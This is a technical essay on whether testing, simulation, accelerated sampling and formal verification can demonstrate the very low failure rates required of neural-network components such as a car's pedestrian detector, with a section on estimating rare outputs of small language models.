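The zero-failure bound applies to a trained neural network as it does to other deterministic software. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) defines the network's probability of failure as Ladkin and Littlewood do for ordinary programs, by adding up the probabilities of the inputs it gets wrong. But the bound's conditions, including independent trials and an unchanged system, are harder for a carmaker to meet with a learned pedestrian detector than with hand-written code.

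### The size of a test set

Developers usually measure an image-recognition network on a test set of labelled images that they kept out of training. If the network gets all 50,000 test images right and the images are independent, the upper bound on its error rate at 95% confidence is 3/50,000, or 6 × 10^-5 errors per image. At 36,000 images an hour, even a perfect test score is therefore consistent with about two errors an hour.

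Most of those errors would be harmless. But the detector was allowed only one dangerous failure in 360 billion images, and demonstrating that rate image by image takes more than a trillion images without one. In a 2021 report on a camera system that guides aircraft to a runway, the FAA and the system's developer, the Zurich start-up Daedalean, estimated that 20 professional annotators would need about six weeks to label a million images. At that rate, the same team would need more than 100,000 years to label a trillion.

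The carmaker can avoid most of this work by labelling only the moments when someone steps into the road. But it first has to find those moments in its recordings, and the people the network overlooked are the hardest to find automatically.

### Generalization bounds

Learning theory's version of the zero-failure bound is called a generalization bound. It guarantees, with probability 1 − δ, that a network's error rate on new inputs differs from its measured error rate by less than a tolerance ε. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean examined how neural networks could be approved for aircraft in a joint project. Generalization was one of the main subjects of their first report, published in 2020, and the 2021 report applies the same approach to the runway system.

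Some of these bounds depend on the network's complexity, meaning the range of patterns that a network of that size could fit, relative to the amount of training data. A network with more adjustable parameters than training images can fit almost anything. Daedalean and the FAA say the classical bounds are usually vacuous for this reason. They either require far too much data or set a limit on the error that is higher than the maximum possible error. Newer methods give bounds that are not vacuous but are still weak. For one network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the guaranteed accuracy was little more than 5%, while the measured accuracy was 65%.

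EASA's guidance asks developers for quantifiable generalization bounds, but according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), it also acknowledges that the bounds from learning theory are typically too loose for large networks. The paper proposes to avoid these bounds by running the network on every point of a grid that covers its input space, comparing each output with a table of correct ones, and storing the exceptions. This removes all error on the grid. The method works for a network that replaces an existing lookup table, but nobody has a table of correct outputs for every possible street scene.

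Developers can also calculate a bound from test results alone, without any theory of how the network learns. Pai arrives at 26,393 independent samples for a tolerance of 0.012. That is what a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives when δ is 0.001:

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

The formula works for any measured error rate, but because it squares ε, small tolerances require very many samples. With the same δ and a tolerance of 10^-5, it requires 38 billion samples. The zero-failure formula requires about 690,000, provided that none of them fails.

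The runway report assumes a test set of a million images, which would take 46 hours of flight to collect at six images a second. It bounds the average and the spread of the network's errors, and this bound holds with probability 1 − 10^-7. The 10^-7 is the chance of having drawn a misleading test set, not a measure of how often the network fails, though it looks like an aviation safety target.

A dangerous failure is likely to be a rare and very large error. If errors follow a normal distribution, only about one in 500 million is more than six standard deviations from the average. If the shape of the distribution is unknown, as many as one in 36 could be that far away. Daedalean and the FAA assumed a normal distribution, but their data departed from it mostly at the extremes, where the dangerous errors are. They also left one runway out of the calculation because the network's errors there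 were biased, most likely because it had too little training data.

The sample sizes in this work range from tens of thousands to a million. These are reasonable for measuring a network's typical accuracy but far too small to demonstrate a failure rate of 10^-7 per hour.

### Correlated images

All these formulas assume independent samples, but successive video frames are not independent. If the detector misses a pedestrian in one frame, it will probably miss the same pedestrian in the next.

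Statisticians handle this by calculating an effective sample size, the number of independent samples that would carry as much information as the correlated ones. If n images come in clips of m images each, and ρ is the correlation between the results for two images from the same clip, then

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

The table applies this formula to a million images from 2,000 clips, each containing 500 images and lasting 50 seconds. The formula is exact for the precision of an average and only approximate for a test that finds no errors, but it gives the right order of magnitude.

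| Correlation within a clip (ρ) | Effective sample size | Bound after no errors (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 3 × 10^-6 per image |
| 0.01 | 167,000 | 1.8 × 10^-5 |
| 0.1 | 19,600 | 1.5 × 10^-4 |
| 0.5 | 4,000 | 7.5 × 10^-4 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 1.5 × 10^-3 |

At a correlation of 0.5, a million images provide about as much evidence as 4,000 independent ones, and the bound is 250 times as high as it would be if all million were independent. Recording images faster hardly helps. Daedalean could have collected its million images in nine hours instead of 46 by recording 30 a second, but the report notes that they would have been less diverse.

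The tester also has to know ρ, which describes how errors cluster. A test without errors gives no information about ρ, so the cautious choice is to set it to 1 and count clips instead of images.

Clips can also be correlated if they come from the same road, the same week or the same camera. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) studies a hypothetical network that would keep an aircraft on the centre line after touchdown. Its developers tested it on 26,396 flight simulator images, all showing the same runway, so the effective sample size for estimating its performance on other runways is one. Daedalean's network was tested on runways that were missing from its training data. Its errors there were more scattered and no longer centred on zero, which suggests that it had memorised some features of the runways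 in that data.

Correlation affects the design of a system as well as its testing. Pai describes a network that warns pilots when an aircraft is taxiing towards a no-entry sign. The network has 12 images in which to detect the sign, and the safety analysis allows a failure probability of 2 × 10^-4 per flight. Suppose, for simplicity, that one detection is enough to trigger the warning. If misses were independent, a network that missed the sign in 49% of images would meet the target, because 0.49^12 is about 1.9 × 10^-4. If the network detected the sign either in all 12 images or in none, it could miss no more than 0.02% of signs. An engineer who wrongly assumes independence could therefore accept a network that misses signs more than 2,000 times too often.

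### Wrong labels

A computer can often check a conventional program's output against a specification. A pedestrian detector's output is checked against labels that people assigned after looking at the images, and those labels can be wrong.

Suppose annotators mislabel one image in 1,000, and the network is wrong on one in 100,000. In a million images there are about 1,000 wrong labels and ten real errors, so when the network and the label disagree, the network is right 99% of the time. When Daedalean examined the images with the largest recorded errors, some showed a very distant or very close runway, but in others the annotation was wrong and the network's answer was correct.

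Rechecking 1,010 disagreements is practical, but it does not catch cases where the label and the network are wrong in the same way, because then no disagreement appears. For example, a person in dark clothing on an unlit road is hard for both the annotator and the network to detect. The network may have learned to ignore such people from training images in which the same annotators overlooked them. The carmaker can have several people label each image, but they will tend to overlook the same pedestrians. Using another network to produce the labels has a similar weakness.

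To support the detector's target, the carmaker would have to know that it had not overlooked even a few dangerous failures in 30 million hours. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, adds that one failure can mask another, and that the tester must record the masked failures too. For example, a safety driver might take the wheel because the car is drifting out of its lane, and never learn that the detector had also missed a cyclist ahead.

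### Drawing tests from a model of the road

A network's accuracy can change a great deal with conditions that a person would barely notice. One network that Paul and colleagues examined was trained only on morning images, and its average squared error was about 45 times as large at night as in the morning. A network trained on all conditions did much better, but its squared error at night was still at least four times as large as at any other time. Its overall score therefore depends heavily on how many night images the tester includes.

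In their second joint report, Daedalean and EASA call a match between the inputs a component receives in use and those identified during development "an essential prerequisite" for any guarantee. But an EASA research project found that developers often do not address whether their data are complete and representative, and that they lack tools for checking.

Wiesbrock, who gave the cats and dogs example, proposes such a tool for automatic trains. Engineers first list everything that can occur in the operating domain, such as types of track, signals, weather and people, and divide each property into classes (wind into calm, weak, moderate and strong). Each combination of classes describes one kind of situation. The engineers then estimate how common each class is and describe how the properties depend on one another, and an algorithm calculates a probability for every combination from this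 information. Finally, the tester draws situations at random with these probabilities, finds or generates an image for each, and counts the errors.

The method makes explicit what a developer means by a failure rate, and anyone can check the assumptions against traffic or weather statistics. Testers can also reuse old test results by reweighting them. If snow made up 20% of the test images but makes up 2% of the modeled conditions, the tester can give each snow image a tenth of its original weight. The tester then has to recalculate the confidence level.

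Wiesbrock's formula gives the length of a test that allows some failures. If the system is twice as good as required, and the risks of passing an inadequate system and rejecting a good one are each 5%, the test needs about 32/p trials, where p is the permitted probability of failure. For the detector, which may miss one person in 100,000, that is 3.2 million emergencies. A test that allows no failures needs only about a tenth as many, but a good system is much less likely to pass it.

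The required number of tests grows further if the target has to hold for every group of people. Wiesbrock imagines a network that may miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses light-skinned people with a probability of 10^-10 and dark-skinned people with a probability of 2 × 10^-8. If the two groups are equally common, the average is about 10^-8 and the network appears to pass, even though it misses dark-skinned people twice as often as allowed. Showing with 95% confidence that the network meets the target for each group takes 300 million people per group without a miss.

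The results also depend on three assumptions, and very low failure rates leave little room for error in any of them.

- The list is complete. A single forgotten situation can invalidate the result, as the unrecorded maintenance mode did in Ladkin and Littlewood's example.
- The probabilities are right. Suppose the model has people in dark clothing on unlit roads in one emergency out of 10,000, and the network misses 1% of them. They contribute 10^-6 to the probability of failure. If they really appear in one emergency out of 1,000, they contribute 10^-5, which is the detector's whole allowance.
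- The network fails equally often throughout each class. Otherwise the images that happen to represent "pedestrian, rain, dusk" may be easier than the rest.

Wiesbrock admits that engineers can hardly divide the domain finely enough to satisfy the last of these, but argues that any approximation is better than none. This is a good argument for measuring 99% accuracy or comparing two networks. But when the target is a failure rate of 10^-7 per hour, the result would depend more on the model of the road than on the network.

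### Situations nobody has seen

Completeness is the hardest of the three because engineers cannot list what they have not thought of. Paul and colleagues expect the operating conditions of most practical networks to be unbounded, so there is always a chance that the network will receive an unfamiliar input and produce a wrong output.

Koopman argues that driverless cars face a long tail of unusual situations, with a huge number of types that are each extremely rare but together fairly common. A car may encounter a person in a chicken costume crossing the road once in a billion kilometres, but it encounters something equally odd much more often.

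The length of the tail determines whether a carmaker can make a car safe by fixing problems as they turn up. Suppose a car meets a dangerous surprise once in a million kilometres on average. If there are ten types of surprise, each occurring once in 10 million kilometres, the carmaker will almost certainly see all ten in 100 million kilometres of testing and can train the network to handle them. If there are 100,000 types, each occurring once in 100 billion kilometres, the carmaker will see only about 100 of them over the same distance. Fixing those leaves 99.9% of the types, so the car is almost as dangerous as before.

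A carmaker can find out which of these worlds it is in without knowing how many types exist. The method is the Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. It needs only the number of types seen exactly once:

chance of a new type per kilometre ≈ types seen exactly once / kilometres driven

If a type occurs at a rate of λ per kilometre, the chance of meeting it exactly once in T kilometres is λT × e^(−λT). The chance of not meeting it at all is e^(−λT), and in that case it adds λ to the rate at which new types appear. Its expected contribution to that rate is therefore λ × e^(−λT), which is the first expression divided by T. Summed over all types, the expected rate at which new types appear equals the expected number of types met exactly once, divided by T.

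If there are ten types, the carmaker will have seen each about ten times after 100 million kilometres, and probably none exactly once. If there are 100,000, it will have seen about 100 of them once each, and the estimate correctly gives one new surprise per million kilometres.

Suppose a test fleet drives a million kilometres and meets 20 types of situation exactly once each. The chance of meeting a new type is then about 2 × 10^-5 per kilometre, which is one every 50,000 kilometres, or every 1,250 hours at 40 km/h. A new situation is not necessarily dangerous, because the detector may handle it correctly. But to stay within 10^-7 dangerous failures per hour, the detector can fail dangerously on at most one in 8,000 new types. Showing this at 95% confidence takes about 24,000 new types without a dangerous failure, and meeting that many at this rate takes about 30 million hours of driving.

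The estimate depends on what counts as a type. An engineer who treats a cyclist with a ladder and a cyclist with a surfboard as separate types will find more types seen only once than one who groups both as "cyclist with large object". The estimate also assumes that the test fleet drives where customers will drive. It is still a useful warning, because a fleet that keeps meeting new types of situation has not driven enough to have seen them all.

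The situations missing from the data also tend to be the dangerous ones. Daedalean divided the possible positions of an aircraft approaching a runway into 1,000 boxes and found data in about 700. The empty boxes covered flight situations too hazardous to enter just to take pictures.

### Retraining and lost test credit

When a programmer repairs an ordinary program, other engineers can read the change and trace which functions use it. The repair may still cause harm, but they have fewer places to look for it. Retraining a network typically adjusts millions of numbers at once, and nearly all of them can affect the answer to any image. A detector retrained to recognise wheelchairs may become slightly worse at recognising children, and engineers could not tell this from the list of changed numbers.

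Earlier test hours still count for the brakes and steering if the new network uses them in similar ways. To test the detector, the carmaker can run the new network on stored recordings. Twenty million hours at 10 images a second are 720 billion images, or about 72 petabytes at 100 kilobytes each, which a large company could store. If the new network misses nobody in those recordings, it has its own failure-free record over the same 20 million hours.

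That credit has limits. Recordings the carmaker used for retraining no longer count as a test, and these probably include the most informative ones, in which the old network failed. The recordings also show what happened with the old network in control, so if the new one would have braked earlier, nobody knows how the pedestrian would have reacted.

Reusing the same recordings weakens the evidence further. A network exactly at the permitted failure rate has a 5% chance of passing a test at 95% confidence. If a carmaker retrained every week, and each version were exactly at that rate with independent test results, the chance that at least one of 50 versions would pass is 92%. Daedalean and the FAA want developers kept away from the final test data for a related reason. Repeatedly checking a network against the same images and adjusting it effectively trains it on them.

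The old network's unrecorded hours on the road do not count towards the bound on the new network's failure rate. They are at most evidence that the carmaker tends to build good networks.

A network can also change without retraining. Developers usually train it on large computers and then compress it to run on smaller ones in the vehicle, for example by storing its numbers less precisely. The two versions can give different answers, so Daedalean and the FAA ask developers to evaluate the network again in its final form.

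The failure rate can change even if the network does not. Paul and colleagues list new or recalibrated sensors among the causes of unfamiliar inputs. Changes on the street can also produce them. As electric scooters became common, a detector trained earlier would have had to detect more and more people standing upright and moving at 20 km/h, and its failure-free hours from previous years would have provided little evidence of how reliably it could do so.

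### Smoothness and adversarial examples

A defender of neural networks can reply that the networks have an advantage over ordinary software. A program can work for every date except 29 February, because a single line of code can treat one value differently from its neighbours. Most image-recognition networks compute their scores smoothly, so a small enough change in the image causes only a small change in the score. If the detector recognises a pedestrian in one image, it should also recognise the same pedestrian a centimetre to the left. Each successful test would then cover a range of similar images instead of just one.

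Suppose the detector's score changes by at most L for each unit of difference between two images. If the detector reports a pedestrian in a test image with a score that is s above its threshold, it must also report one in every image that differs from the test image by less than s/L. With a small L and enough test images, these sets of nearby images might cover much of what the car will see.

Adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly to make a network fail, show how small the neighbourhoods can be. In the best-known case, which Wiesbrock mentions, a network classified a picture of a panda as a gibbon after researchers added a pattern too faint for people to notice. The network was still mathematically smooth, but its score changed so steeply in the direction of that pattern that even a faint one changed the answer. Two ordinary photographs of the same pedestrian differ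 far more than the two panda pictures did, so a correct answer on one does not guarantee a correct answer on the other.

Engineers can prove that some networks have no such weak points around a given image, but the proofs are much easier for small networks. The developers of the network studied by Paul and colleagues shrank each picture to 8 by 16 pixels to keep the network simple enough for a verification tool to analyse. A pedestrian 50 metres away would disappear at that resolution.

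However, adversarial examples do not prove that networks fail often in normal use. Someone has to search for the harmful pattern, whereas rain and shadows change images without any such search, and random noise of the same strength usually leaves the network's answer unchanged. Daedalean and the FAA also point out that deep networks consistently generalize very well in practice, although classical theory gives little reason to expect this. Evidently, some property of networks and natural images makes success on one set of images a good guide to success on similar ones.

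Smoothness is therefore a fair reason to trust a measured accuracy of 99% on new images of the same kind. But the detector's target concerns the exceptions. To assess those, the carmaker would need to know how sharply the network's output can change as the image changes, and how far each real scene is from the nearest tested one. For full-resolution street scenes, it can at best estimate how sharply the output can change, and some scenes will be far from anything in the test because rare scenes form a long tail.

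## Whether simulation and accelerated testing can close the gap

The case against life testing assumes that an hour of testing takes an hour. Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that act rarely and that a computer can test quickly. Let R be the time one test takes, K the number of inputs the system handles per hour, t the length of a mission in hours and P the permitted probability of failure during the mission. The expected test time until the first failure is then

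R × K × t / P

The table applies this to a failure probability of 10^-9 on a ten-hour mission, with one computer that runs a test every 0.1 seconds.

| How often the system acts | Tests until one expected failure | Test time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times a second | 3.6 × 10^14 | 1.14 million years |
| Once a second | 3.6 × 10^13 | 114,000 years |
| Once a minute | 6 × 10^11 | 1,900 years |
| Once an hour | 10^10 | 31.7 years |
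| Once a day | 4.2 × 10^8 | 1.3 years |
| Once a month | 1.4 × 10^7 | 16 days |

A claim at 95% confidence requires three times as long without a failure. For the system that acts once a day, this is about four years, which is slow but possible.

Butler and Finelli considered even this table optimistic. Testers cannot choose K, and flight controls need at least ten inputs a second. Designers of real-time systems usually use all the computing power they have, so a system that acts less often tends to do more work each time, and R grows as K falls. Faster testing does not make reliability growth models practical either. Based on the six programs from the Boeing experiment, finding the last necessary bug in a system with one input a minute would take 19 to 66 years, even if testing ran 1,000 times faster than operation.

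The pedestrian detector faces an emergency only once in 100 hours, so for missed pedestrians it resembles one of the slow systems. If a simulator can generate the ten seconds around each of the 300,000 emergencies in the detector's test, one computer running it at normal speed can finish in five weeks. False alarms are harder because they can happen at any moment of ordinary driving, but 10,000 computers could simulate 30 million hours in about four months. A carmaker can therefore simulate enough hours, but the claim still depends on whether the simulated emergencies look like real ones and occur in the right proportions.

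### The cost of plain simulation

Stricter targets are still expensive to check, even in simulation. The simplest method is to draw situations at random with their real frequencies, run each one and count the failures. If failures have probability p and the tester makes N runs, the variance of the estimate relative to the square of p is (1 − p)/(pN), as *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) notes. For small p, the typical relative error is therefore

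1 / √(pN)

A relative error of 10% requires an average of 100 failures (pN = 100), which takes 10^11 runs when p is 10^-9. At one second per run, a single processor would need about 3,200 years and 10,000 processors about four months. A tester who only wants an upper limit and sees no failures can stop after 3 × 10^9 runs.

Nearly all of these runs are wasted on situations that the system handles easily. Accelerated methods try to spend them where failures are likely.

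### Importance sampling

Importance sampling means testing mostly on dangerous situations and reweighting the results to recover the real failure rate. Let p(x) be the probability of situation x in real use and q(x) its probability in the test. After n tests, the estimated probability of failure is

(1/n) × sum of p(x)/q(x) over all tests that ended in failure

A failure in a situation that the tester has made 1,000 times more common than it is in real use counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average as long as q(x) is above zero wherever a failure can occur.

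Suppose one emergency in 10,000 involves a person in dark clothing on an unlit road, and the detector misses 1% of these people and nobody else. Its probability of failure on demand is 10^-6, and seeing 100 misses would take 100 million plain runs. The tester instead draws half of all tests from the dark roads. Each of these tests has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 20,000 tests, about 10,000 are on dark roads and about 100 end in a miss. The estimate is

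100 × 0.0002 / 20,000 = 10^-6

with the same 10% relative error as the 100 million plain runs. The test is 5,000 times shorter.

A related technique, multilevel splitting, breaks a rare failure into a chain of more common steps. The tester keeps the runs that came closest to failing, restarts from them with small random changes, and repeats. If each of nine steps has a probability of 0.1, the failure has a probability of 10^-9. With 1,000 runs per step, or 9,000 in total, the estimate would ideally have a relative error of 28%. Plain simulation would need about 12 billion runs to match that. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of driverless car testing in industry, said they already used similar methods but had trouble when a scenario involved many variables.

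### Failures outside the sampled region

The tester in the example already knew that dark roads were the problem. Suppose the detector also misses 30% of people lying in the road, who are involved in one emergency in 100,000. These misses add 3 × 10^-6 to the probability of failure, raising it to 4 × 10^-6. The 20,000 tests include only about 10,000 emergencies away from dark roads, so there is a 97% chance that the tester never sees such a miss. The tester then reports about 10^-6, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 1.2 × 10^-6, when the true value is four times as high.

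In the other 3% of cases, one such miss is added to the sum with a weight of about 2, which makes the estimate about 25 times too high. The method gives the right answer on average over many repetitions, but a carmaker runs the test once, and the result will usually be too low and look precise. The interval is calculated from the failures that occurred, so it is no wider when a whole class of failures is missing.

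In *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) deliberately produced this error using a two-variable problem with two separate failure regions. They applied a common method that searches automatically for a good test distribution. When the method could concentrate on only one region, it gave about half the true failure probability while reporting a relative error below 5%. Multilevel splitting underestimated the probability by 30% to 40% on the same problem.

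Their remedy is to estimate an upper limit on the failure probability. A neural network learns which situations cause failures, and the method adjusts the boundary of that region to include every dangerous situation, even if some safe ones are included too. Importance sampling then estimates the probability of the enlarged region. In a simulated example, a car followed another vehicle for 60 seconds while the leader accelerated and braked at random. Checking whether the crash probability was below 10^-8 took 1,000 runs and about 400 seconds, compared with an estimated 3.7 months of plain simulation.

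The guarantee holds only if every situation more extreme than a dangerous one is also dangerous. That is plausible for a car following another, where harder braking by the leader makes a crash more likely. The car in the example was also controlled by a simple formula. The inputs to a camera network have no such order from safe to dangerous. More light usually helps the network detect a pedestrian, but a low sun can blind the camera, and adversarial examples show that the network can fail on one image and succeed on all the obvious variations of it.

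### Experiments with driverless cars

Traffic involves so many variables that importance sampling can break down even when the tester knows which situations are dangerous. The weight of a run is the product of the weights of all the choices made in it. If a tester makes each of 100 successive choices 10% more likely than in reality, the run's weight falls to about 1/14,000. Small differences between runs then produce large differences in weight, and a few runs dominate the estimate. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, point out that the estimate's variance can grow exponentially with the number of variables, which is why most earlier studies covered only short scenes with a few vehicles. They use "curse of rarity" for the related problem that a neural network learns very little about crashes from driving data, because almost all of the data contain no information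 about crashes.

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in Nature in 2023 by Feng, Sun and colleagues from the same University of Michigan group, describes a method that addresses both problems. The simulated traffic behaves naturally almost all the time. At critical moments, a neural network sets the probability that the most threatening nearby car makes a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in. Nearly every other choice keeps its natural probability, so the weights stay manageable. Ordinary training on the full data failed, whereas the group's method trained the network after discarding the moments when no crash was near, which were more than 99% of the data.

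The table shows how many tests they needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

| Setting | Tests with natural traffic | Tests with trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,800 | 2,400 |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
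| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

On the test tracks, a real car running the open-source driving software Autoware reacted to virtual vehicles. For the short highway, Feng and colleagues ran 234 million simulated tests with natural traffic and found the same crash rate as with their accelerated method, about 1.6 × 10^-7 per test, which is good evidence that the method works at this level of rarity. The largest speed-ups have not been checked this way, because nobody could run 25 million laps of a test track. One version of their training procedure gave crash rates that were too low, and they discovered this only by comparing them with the plain simulation results. Such a comparison would be much harder to obtain for a failure rate of 10^-9.

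The study varied only the roads and the movements of other vehicles, not the weather or pedestrians. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested a newer version of Autoware more extensively. The software passed 6 of the 14 kinds of situation tested. When a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, it collided in 79% of the test cases. In about 3,500 simulated laps of an urban course, it had 3 × 10^-3 crashes per mile, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The tests also revealed a fault that left the car stuck in a roundabout, which the developers then fixed.

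These results are useful for improving Autoware, but they do not show that the method can confirm a very low failure rate. At 3 × 10^-3 crashes per mile, plain simulation would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that commercial planning software fails far less often than the standard driver models researchers use, which makes it harder to test. The paper leaves for future work the problem of a search that keeps finding one type of failure and so underestimates the failure rate.

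### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses are much more common than crashes, and a carmaker can record how close each one came to a crash. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small values, gives a formula for estimating how often crashes would happen from these records. Engineers also use it to estimate the height of a once-in-1,000-years flood from a few decades of measurements.

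The tester first chooses a measure of closeness, such as the smallest time to collision during an encounter, and counts every encounter below a threshold u as a near miss. A crash is an encounter in which the measure reaches zero. If the threshold is strict enough, the amounts by which near misses fall below it approximately follow a known family of curves, called generalized Pareto distributions, and

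crash rate = near-miss rate × (1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ describes how far a typical near miss falls below the threshold, and ξ describes how quickly more extreme near misses become rare. When ξ is zero, the second factor becomes e^(−u/σ). The tester estimates both σ and ξ from the near misses.

Suppose a fleet drives 100,000 hours and records 1,000 near misses with less than one second to collision, and σ is 0.1 seconds. These figures are invented.

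| ξ | Chance that a near miss is a crash | Crashes per hour |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.05 | 9.5 × 10^-7 | 9.5 × 10^-9 |
| 0 | 4.5 × 10^-5 | 4.5 × 10^-7 |
| 0.05 | 3.0 × 10^-4 | 3.0 × 10^-6 |
| 0.1 | 9.8 × 10^-4 | 9.8 × 10^-6 |

With 1,000 near misses, the 95% interval for ξ extends about 0.06 in each direction. Moving ξ from −0.05 to 0.05 changes the crash rate by a factor of more than 300. The table holds σ fixed, and fitting σ and ξ together narrows the range somewhat. The method needs only a small fraction of the 30 million hours, but its estimate could be well above or below 10^-7.

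The extrapolation also assumes that a crash is a near miss that went slightly further. This is reasonable when the car detects the pedestrian but brakes a little late, because late braking produces many near misses for every collision. It is doubtful when the detector misses the pedestrian entirely, because a car that brakes comfortably for everyone it detects may record no near misses before it hits someone it doesn't detect. Any near misses in the record would then reflect how well the brakes and planning software work, even though the detection network caused the crashes.

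A simulator can be used to test the assumption, because it can produce both near misses and crashes. Feng and colleagues found that their accelerated tests reproduced the natural distributions of several near-miss measures, including time to collision. A tester could fit the curve to the near-miss data and compare the predicted crash rate with the simulated one. Agreement would support the extrapolation for the kinds of failure the simulator contains.

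### Rare outputs of language models

Researchers have also tried rare-event methods on small language models, which predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They can run these models billions of times to measure the true probability of a rare output, then check how close each method's estimate comes.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested estimation methods on models with one, two and four layers, using eight kinds of random input text. They ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs and selected tokens that it predicted with a probability between 10^-9 and 10^-5. Each method then had to estimate these probabilities with only 65,536 runs, too few for plain sampling to find most of the tokens even once.

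One study compared ways to estimate how often a language model produces a rare token. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the token, while the other methods need no example of such an input. The best of these other methods records the network's internal activity on n inputs, splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This yields n² artificial records, or 4.3 billion from 65,536 runs, and the method counts how many would produce the token. It is accurate only if the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. Importance sampling gave better estimates in the experiments, and both did better than plain sampling.

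Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods that don't search for failures, because some failures are practically impossible to find. For example, if a program outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody can find an input that gives a particular hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to calculate by treating the output as random.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, also report that searching for inputs often finds nothing for the rarest tokens, so the estimate is zero. The method that recombines internal records avoids zeros but tends to overestimate. They propose multilevel splitting on the network's internal activity, which is often more accurate but relies on a fitted model of normal activity. For a safety claim, a method that tends to overestimate may be preferable to a more accurate one whose estimates are sometimes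 far too low.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, keep the input fixed and study the randomness in the model's choice of words. They alter the model's weights until a rare event becomes common, generate text with the altered model, and reweight each text by how likely the original model was to produce it. They tested more than 300 events on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For one family of events with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-7, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included.

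On the smaller model, estimates from 128 samples each fell within a factor of about 16 of the true value in 95% of repetitions, on average across the events with probabilities below 10^-7. This is impressive for events that plain sampling would produce less than once in ten million runs. But a factor of 16 is more than one safety integrity level, so using such an estimate for a safety target would require a large margin.

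Yang and colleagues contrast their work with a 2025 method by Jones and colleagues, which forecasts how the risk of a rare behaviour grows as a model receives more queries. The method extrapolates from how likely each query in a smaller set is to elicit the behaviour. Like extrapolation from near misses, it needs far fewer observations than direct counting, but it depends on the trend continuing beyond the data.

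### Combining proof with sampling

If a mathematical proof rules out failures for most inputs, the tester only has to sample the rest. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) describes a tool that does this for ordinary programs. It divides the possible inputs into regions according to the program's branches and uses an automatic prover to check whether the program behaves the same way throughout each region. Regions with a proof need no tests, so the tool samples only inside the others. At each step, it chooses between another proof attempt and more samples, based on which would reduce the uncertainty more for the same effort.

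In their example, a safety monitor receives a number x and always returns the right answer when x is below 50. Whether it fails at 50 or above depends on a condition too complicated for the prover. These inputs make up about 0.57% of real use. Once the prover has proved the monitor correct below 50, the tool samples only the remaining inputs, so each test is about 175 times as informative as one drawn from all inputs.

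If the inputs without a proof have total probability w, showing at 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most τ takes

n = 3w/τ

failure-free tests. For τ = 10^-9, plain sampling needs 3 billion tests. A proof covering 99.9% of real use reduces this to 3 million, and one covering all but a millionth reduces it to 3,000. Ray and Thakkar calculated these figures and did not run tests at that level. In an experiment with a failure probability near 0.7%, their tool needed about 520 runs to decide whether the program met a limit very close to its true rate, while plain sampling had not decided after 200,000.

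The formula identifies an exception to the 1993 argument, since the evidence from a proof does not depend on test hours. However, the tool handles only programs that calculate with whole numbers, and the tester must know exactly how often each input occurs. Ray and Thakkar started with 601 programs from a standard collection and kept 126 after removing those that were unsuitable or took too long. The tool gave an exact answer for 59 of the 126, and plain sampling gave a narrower interval than the tool for 62.

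If the carmaker could prove that the network detects the pedestrian in 99.9% of the emergencies that can occur, the test would shrink from 300,000 emergencies to 300, all drawn from the remaining 0.1%.

### What formal verification of a network proves

Formal verification proves that a neural network's output has a stated property for every input in a stated set. A typical property is that a detector still reports a pedestrian in a particular photograph when every pixel changes by at most 1%. Many networks consist of units that output either zero or a weighted sum of their inputs. If the units that output zero are known, the whole network reduces to a linear formula that a computer can check easily. But even 300 units have about 10^90 possible combinations of zero and nonzero outputs. Verification programs can rule out large groups of combinations at once, but the work still grows quickly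 with the size of the network.

Such a proof is stronger than any number of tests within its set of inputs, but it provides no information about inputs outside that set. As Ray and Thakkar explain, verification checks whether any input causes a failure, while reliability estimation estimates what share of real use such inputs make up. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the network can fail, but it might do so once a day or once in a billion years. If the verifier proves that the set contains no counterexample, the failure probability is at most the probability of meeting an input outside the set.

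For photographs, that limit is usually close to 100%. Suppose a carmaker proves the property for small changes to each of a million photographs. Ordinary photographs differ so much that a new one will almost never be close enough to any of the million for the proofs to cover it. The proofs may be a reason to expect fewer failures elsewhere, but they do not give a failure rate.

Proofs are more useful for networks with a few numerical inputs, such as altitude and speed, because a finite number of regions can cover the whole range of inputs. The statement to be proved must also be easy to write down. An engineer can specify that an aircraft should turn left when another approaches from the right, but nobody has a formula that separates all images with a pedestrian from all those without one.

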